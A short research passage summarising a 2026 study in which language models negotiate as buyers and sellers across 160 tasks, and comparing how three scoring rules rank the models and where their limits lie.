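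In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), language models negotiate as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. The three rules rank the models almost identically, and only nearly tied models change places. The rules only score completed negotiations, so this doesn't show that training on them would produce similar policies. Buyer and seller scores are also easier to compare than those of annotator groups, because a failed negotiation gives both sides a score of 0, and the task specifies the payoffs, so they don't have to be inferred from people's choices.
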